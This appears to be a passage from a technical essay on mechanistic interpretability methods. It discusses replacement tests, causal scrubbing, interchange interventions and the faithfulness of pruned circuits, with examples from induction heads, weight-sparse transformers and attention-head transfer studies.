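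Replacement functions vary in flexibility, and some have too few parameters to memorise anything. In the bracket model, Gao and colleagues replaced one number written by an attention layer with a linear function of the number that the previous attention layer had written to the same coordinate. The loss on the whole training distribution rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the number to zero. A straight line has only a slope and an intercept, so it could hardly do this well unless the two numbers were closely related.

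The substitute must also be chosen independently of the test results. A researcher who tries twenty hand-written attention patterns and reports the best one has fitted the pattern to the prompts, even without using gradient descent. Testing the best pattern on new prompts largely removes this problem, as long as the new prompts don't share accidental regularities with the old ones.

### Being replaceable by a function and computing it

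Even if a simple substitute passes a sensitive test on varied prompts, the component may not compute what the substitute computes. Its output may differ from the substitute's in ways that don't affect later layers, or self-repair may compensate for the difference. Comparing the two outputs directly can rule out these explanations, but even if the outputs match, the component and the substitute may produce them by different steps.

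Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing explanations of neural networks, makes this problem explicit. A researcher first states which parts of the network carry which information, then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If the loss rises, the explanation is missing something.

Before a causal scrubbing test, the researcher may rewrite any function as another that gives the same result on every input. The method's developers acknowledge that this permits rewrites that explain nothing. For example, a lookup table that lists the answer for every input is always a valid rewrite. If the function includes the loss calculation and the model is perfect, the constant zero is also valid, because the loss is zero on every input. The developers designed causal scrubbing to check a proposed explanation, not to guarantee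 that the explanation describes a mechanism.

Requiring the substitute to be simple would exclude the lookup table but not the constant zero. The constant is uninformative because it replaces the whole model together with its loss. Replacing one component at a time leaves less of the mechanism hidden inside the substitute, though it still doesn't reveal the steps within that component.

### What induction heads read

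The developers' study of induction heads gives a real example of this difference. They used a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and tested it on tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from another text raised the loss to 0.213. The table shows how much of this 0.053 increase each explanation avoided. For the first three columns of results, they applied the explanation to only one kind of input to the induction heads, and for the last they applied it to all of them.

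| What the induction heads need | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself for queries and values, and one previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads' usual contribution from the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with three recent tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with the real output of four first-layer heads for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
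| As in the third row, with three of those heads attending only to their own position for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The second and third explanations resemble linear OV replacement. The first-layer heads kept their value and output weights, but their attention patterns came from another text. This worked poorly for three heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token, because the positions of those copies differ between texts.

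The last row shows that these three heads didn't need to find the copies. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same vector, so attending to the copies gives nearly the same output as attending only to the current position. A fixed own-position pattern could therefore stand in for patterns that follow the content of the text. (The experiment also added the remaining difference between the two outputs, taken from the other text.)

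The heads' attention patterns show that they search for matching tokens, but this result suggests that the search makes little difference to what the induction heads' queries receive. So a passed replacement test can support a claim about what a component contributes without supporting one about how the component produces it.

A defender of the original argument can accept this and define a component's role as its contribution to the rest of the model. On that definition, a substitute that can replace the component comes close to having the same role. But the substitute should then also respond as the component does when other parts of the model change, and ordinary prompts may never test this.

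### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a more demanding standard. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out its theory in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They distinguish hard interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with a constant, from soft interventions, which can replace it with any function. Constant replacement is a hard intervention, and linear OV replacement is a soft one.

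In this theory, a simple causal model describes a network correctly if each of the model's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Giving the same outputs for the same inputs isn't enough, because many algorithms can do that. Geiger and colleagues want to exclude "just-so" stories, which sound plausible but have no connection to the network's internal workings.

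The usual way to check the correspondence is to make the same interchange intervention in both models and compare their outputs. The intervention replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the outputs agree.

Suppose component K writes k, which is +1 on some prompts and −1 on others. A later component, C, reads k and writes a copy, and the model outputs the sum of the two. A researcher replaces C with a program that reads the prompt and works out the same number. On every prompt, both versions output +2 or −2 together. The researcher then runs a prompt where k is +1 but swaps in K's output from a prompt where it was −1:

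- Original: C copies the swapped value, so the output is −1 − 1 = −2.
- With the program: the program still reads the prompt and writes +1, so the output is −1 + 1 = 0.

The program produced C's output on every prompt without computing it from K. The programs that Hayes and colleagues used to replace attention patterns could have the same flaw, because they take the text as input and don't use the residual stream.

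Asiaee's experiments suggest how large this failure can be. In the small image classifier, one method replaced half of the 256 hidden units in the last layer with affine functions of the remaining units. In one experiment, the altered network classified 86–87% of ordinary test images correctly. In another, each remaining unit had a 50% chance of taking its value from a different image, and the altered network agreed with the original only 28% of the time. Replacing half of the units with constants, using Asiaee's logit score to choose the units, gave 68% agreement.

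This makes sense because units in the same layer don't compute their values from one another, so changing one unit in the original network leaves its neighbours unchanged. The affine functions' outputs, however, change whenever the units they depend on change. These functions can predict the missing values on ordinary images because the units vary together, but the swaps break that correlation.

Interchange accuracy can also be misleading if the experimenter has too much freedom to choose which parts of the network correspond to which variables. Asiaee cites work showing that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear correspondence can give high accuracy even for a network with random weights. This is the memorising transcoder's problem in another form. Asiaee's own tests avoid it because each remaining unit always corresponds to itself.

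### A bound on disagreement

Asiaee also proves that two models must agree on most swaps if the replacement changes the logits only a little and the original model's decisions are clear. The logit distortion D is the average squared length of the difference between the two models' logit vectors, taken over prompts and swaps. The margin is the original model's highest logit minus its second highest. Let M(t) be the fraction of cases where the margin is at most t. For any positive number ε,

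agreement ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D/ε²

If no logit changes by more than ε, the gap between the highest logit and any other shrinks by at most 2ε, because the highest can fall by ε while the other rises by ε. The top answer therefore can't change if the margin was larger than 2ε. Disagreement requires either a margin of at most 2ε, which occurs with frequency M(2ε), or a logit that changes by more than ε, which occurs with frequency at most D/ε².

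Suppose D is 0.02 and the margin is at most 1 in 5% of cases. With ε = 0.5, the large changes occur in at most 0.02/0.25 = 8% of cases, so the two models agree on at least 100 − 5 − 8 = 87% of swaps. If the margin is never below 2, choosing ε just under 1 raises the guarantee to about 98%.

Because the formula adds up changes across all logits, it can be useless for a language model. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If every logit changes by 0.01, D is about 5 and the bound with ε = 1 falls below zero, even though no answer with a margin above 0.02 could have changed. An intermediate step in Asiaee's proof uses the largest change to any single logit instead of D. For a large vocabulary, measuring how often that change exceeds ε gives a much better guarantee.

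The guarantee covers only the top answer, and only on the kinds of prompts and swaps that the experimenter measured. It also can't ensure that the top answer stays the same when the original model's top two answers are nearly tied, however small the distortion is.

### Circuits that work with means but fail causal scrubbing

The weight-sparse transformers show how much a large constant replacement can establish and where stronger tests may give different results. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when every node outside it was fixed at its mean value over the training data. A node, such as a single neuron or one coordinate of the residual stream, is much smaller than a component. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth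 as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

These circuits are also necessary, because replacing them with mean values while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

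First, node values that supposedly mean the same thing should be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues approximated a test of this by allowing each node only two values. The circuits still worked for some tasks but not for others. The failures count against explanations in which a node is either on or off, but not against those in which intermediate values are meaningful. In the bracket circuit, for example, one node has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

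The other requirement is that irrelevant nodes can take any value they have on ordinary text. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this much harder to meet than replacement with means. The developers of causal scrubbing prefer random values because a mean can produce activations the model never encounters and remove variation the model depends on. Gao and colleagues reply that unfamiliar activations should harm performance far more often than help it, so means are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

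Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing supports part of this reply. If the loss stays low when nodes outside the circuit are replaced with their means, the circuit can perform the task without prompt-specific information from those nodes, and any extra damage from random values is spoofing. But this shows only what the circuit can do when the other nodes are held constant. In the full model, those nodes vary with the prompt, and the network may rely on them to produce the same answer.

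*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 LessWrong post, makes this objection. It reports replicating the main results and gives evidence that the circuits don't match the models' real computations. The post therefore disputes what the pruned circuits explain, not whether they perform the tasks.

### Heads whose supposed computation did not transfer

Several kinds of evidence can indicate that an attention head is important and still leave its role uncertain. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke looked for heads that damaged performance when zeroed, contained readable information about the task, and repaired the damage when restored. Quirke also asked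 whether moving a head's activation to another prompt would move the computation that the head supposedly represented.

One head in a Qwen model looked promising. It belonged to a set of five heads whose removal reduced the log-probability of correct answers on time calculations by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring this head's activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then took the head's activation from a prompt that required adding times and copied it into a prompt that required subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats.

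Copying an activation from another prompt with the same operation as the target raised the score by even more than that, 1.338 nats. So the head was moving something about the source prompt, but not specifically the instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer. The heads might still represent the operation in a form that the target prompt overrides. In one control, adding a vector known to represent a task raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. Quirke also trained three toy models as a control, and only one developed a compact state that could override the instruction. Quirke therefore concludes only that importance, readability and repair don't show that a transferable state exists, and leaves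 open whether there is one.

Quirke zeroed the heads, so a head that only supplies a constant bias would also have appeared necessary, and restoring its activation would have repaired the damage. Constant replacement would help test for this. If an optimal constant repaired nearly as much damage as restoring the activation, the model could choose between adding and subtracting on these prompts without the head's variation. If no constant did, the varying information would matter, but it might not specify the operation.

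### When matching behaviour is enough

Someone who only wants a smaller model needs it to perform well, even if it reaches its answers differently from the original. After Asiaee retrained the pruned versions of DeiT-Tiny, every selection method came within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy, and the highest single score came from removing three quarters of the units at random. This is a success for compression, but all it shows about the mechanism is that the retrained network didn't need those particular units.

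Predicting a model's answers can also require less than explaining its mechanism. If a simple substitute reliably predicts the answers on the prompts of interest, the substitute's internal steps may not matter. They may not matter for a modest circuit claim either, such as "on these prompts, this head's output need not vary". Interchange interventions would test something beyond that claim, so accepting it shouldn't require them.

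A test result can mislead when it is applied beyond the conditions of the test. A substitute fitted to normal prompts may stop matching the component it replaces after further training, after an edit to another component, or on prompts designed to make the model fail. The memorising transcoder would reproduce the outputs it was trained on but give a wrong account of what happens when one input changes. Interchange interventions and predictions about new errors are useful because they test the substitute under changes of this kind.

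### What a failed replacement refutes

A failed replacement refutes the substitute as tested, but it doesn't show that the component plays no part in the circuit. If even the best constant fails, that is evidence that the component belongs in the circuit. A linear OV replacement may fail only because of a poor choice of attention pattern.

The first explanation of the induction heads avoided only 35% of the loss increase, which showed that its account of their inputs was incomplete. The evidence that the heads help with repeated text still stood, since replacing their outputs had already raised the loss. In separate tests, the account of the values was mostly right, at 90%, while the account of the queries was badly wrong, at 51%. Adding other first-layer heads and more recent tokens to the explanation then recovered much of the missing performance.

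But repeated repairs can weaken the explanation. Restoring the real outputs of four first-layer heads brought the score to 91%, but left unexplained what determines where those heads attend. Replacing three of them with own-position attention lowered the score to 86% but explained more, because it specified where those three heads attend. A researcher who changes a hypothesis after every failure should report which parts of the original model each change kept, and test the final version on prompts not used in the revisions.
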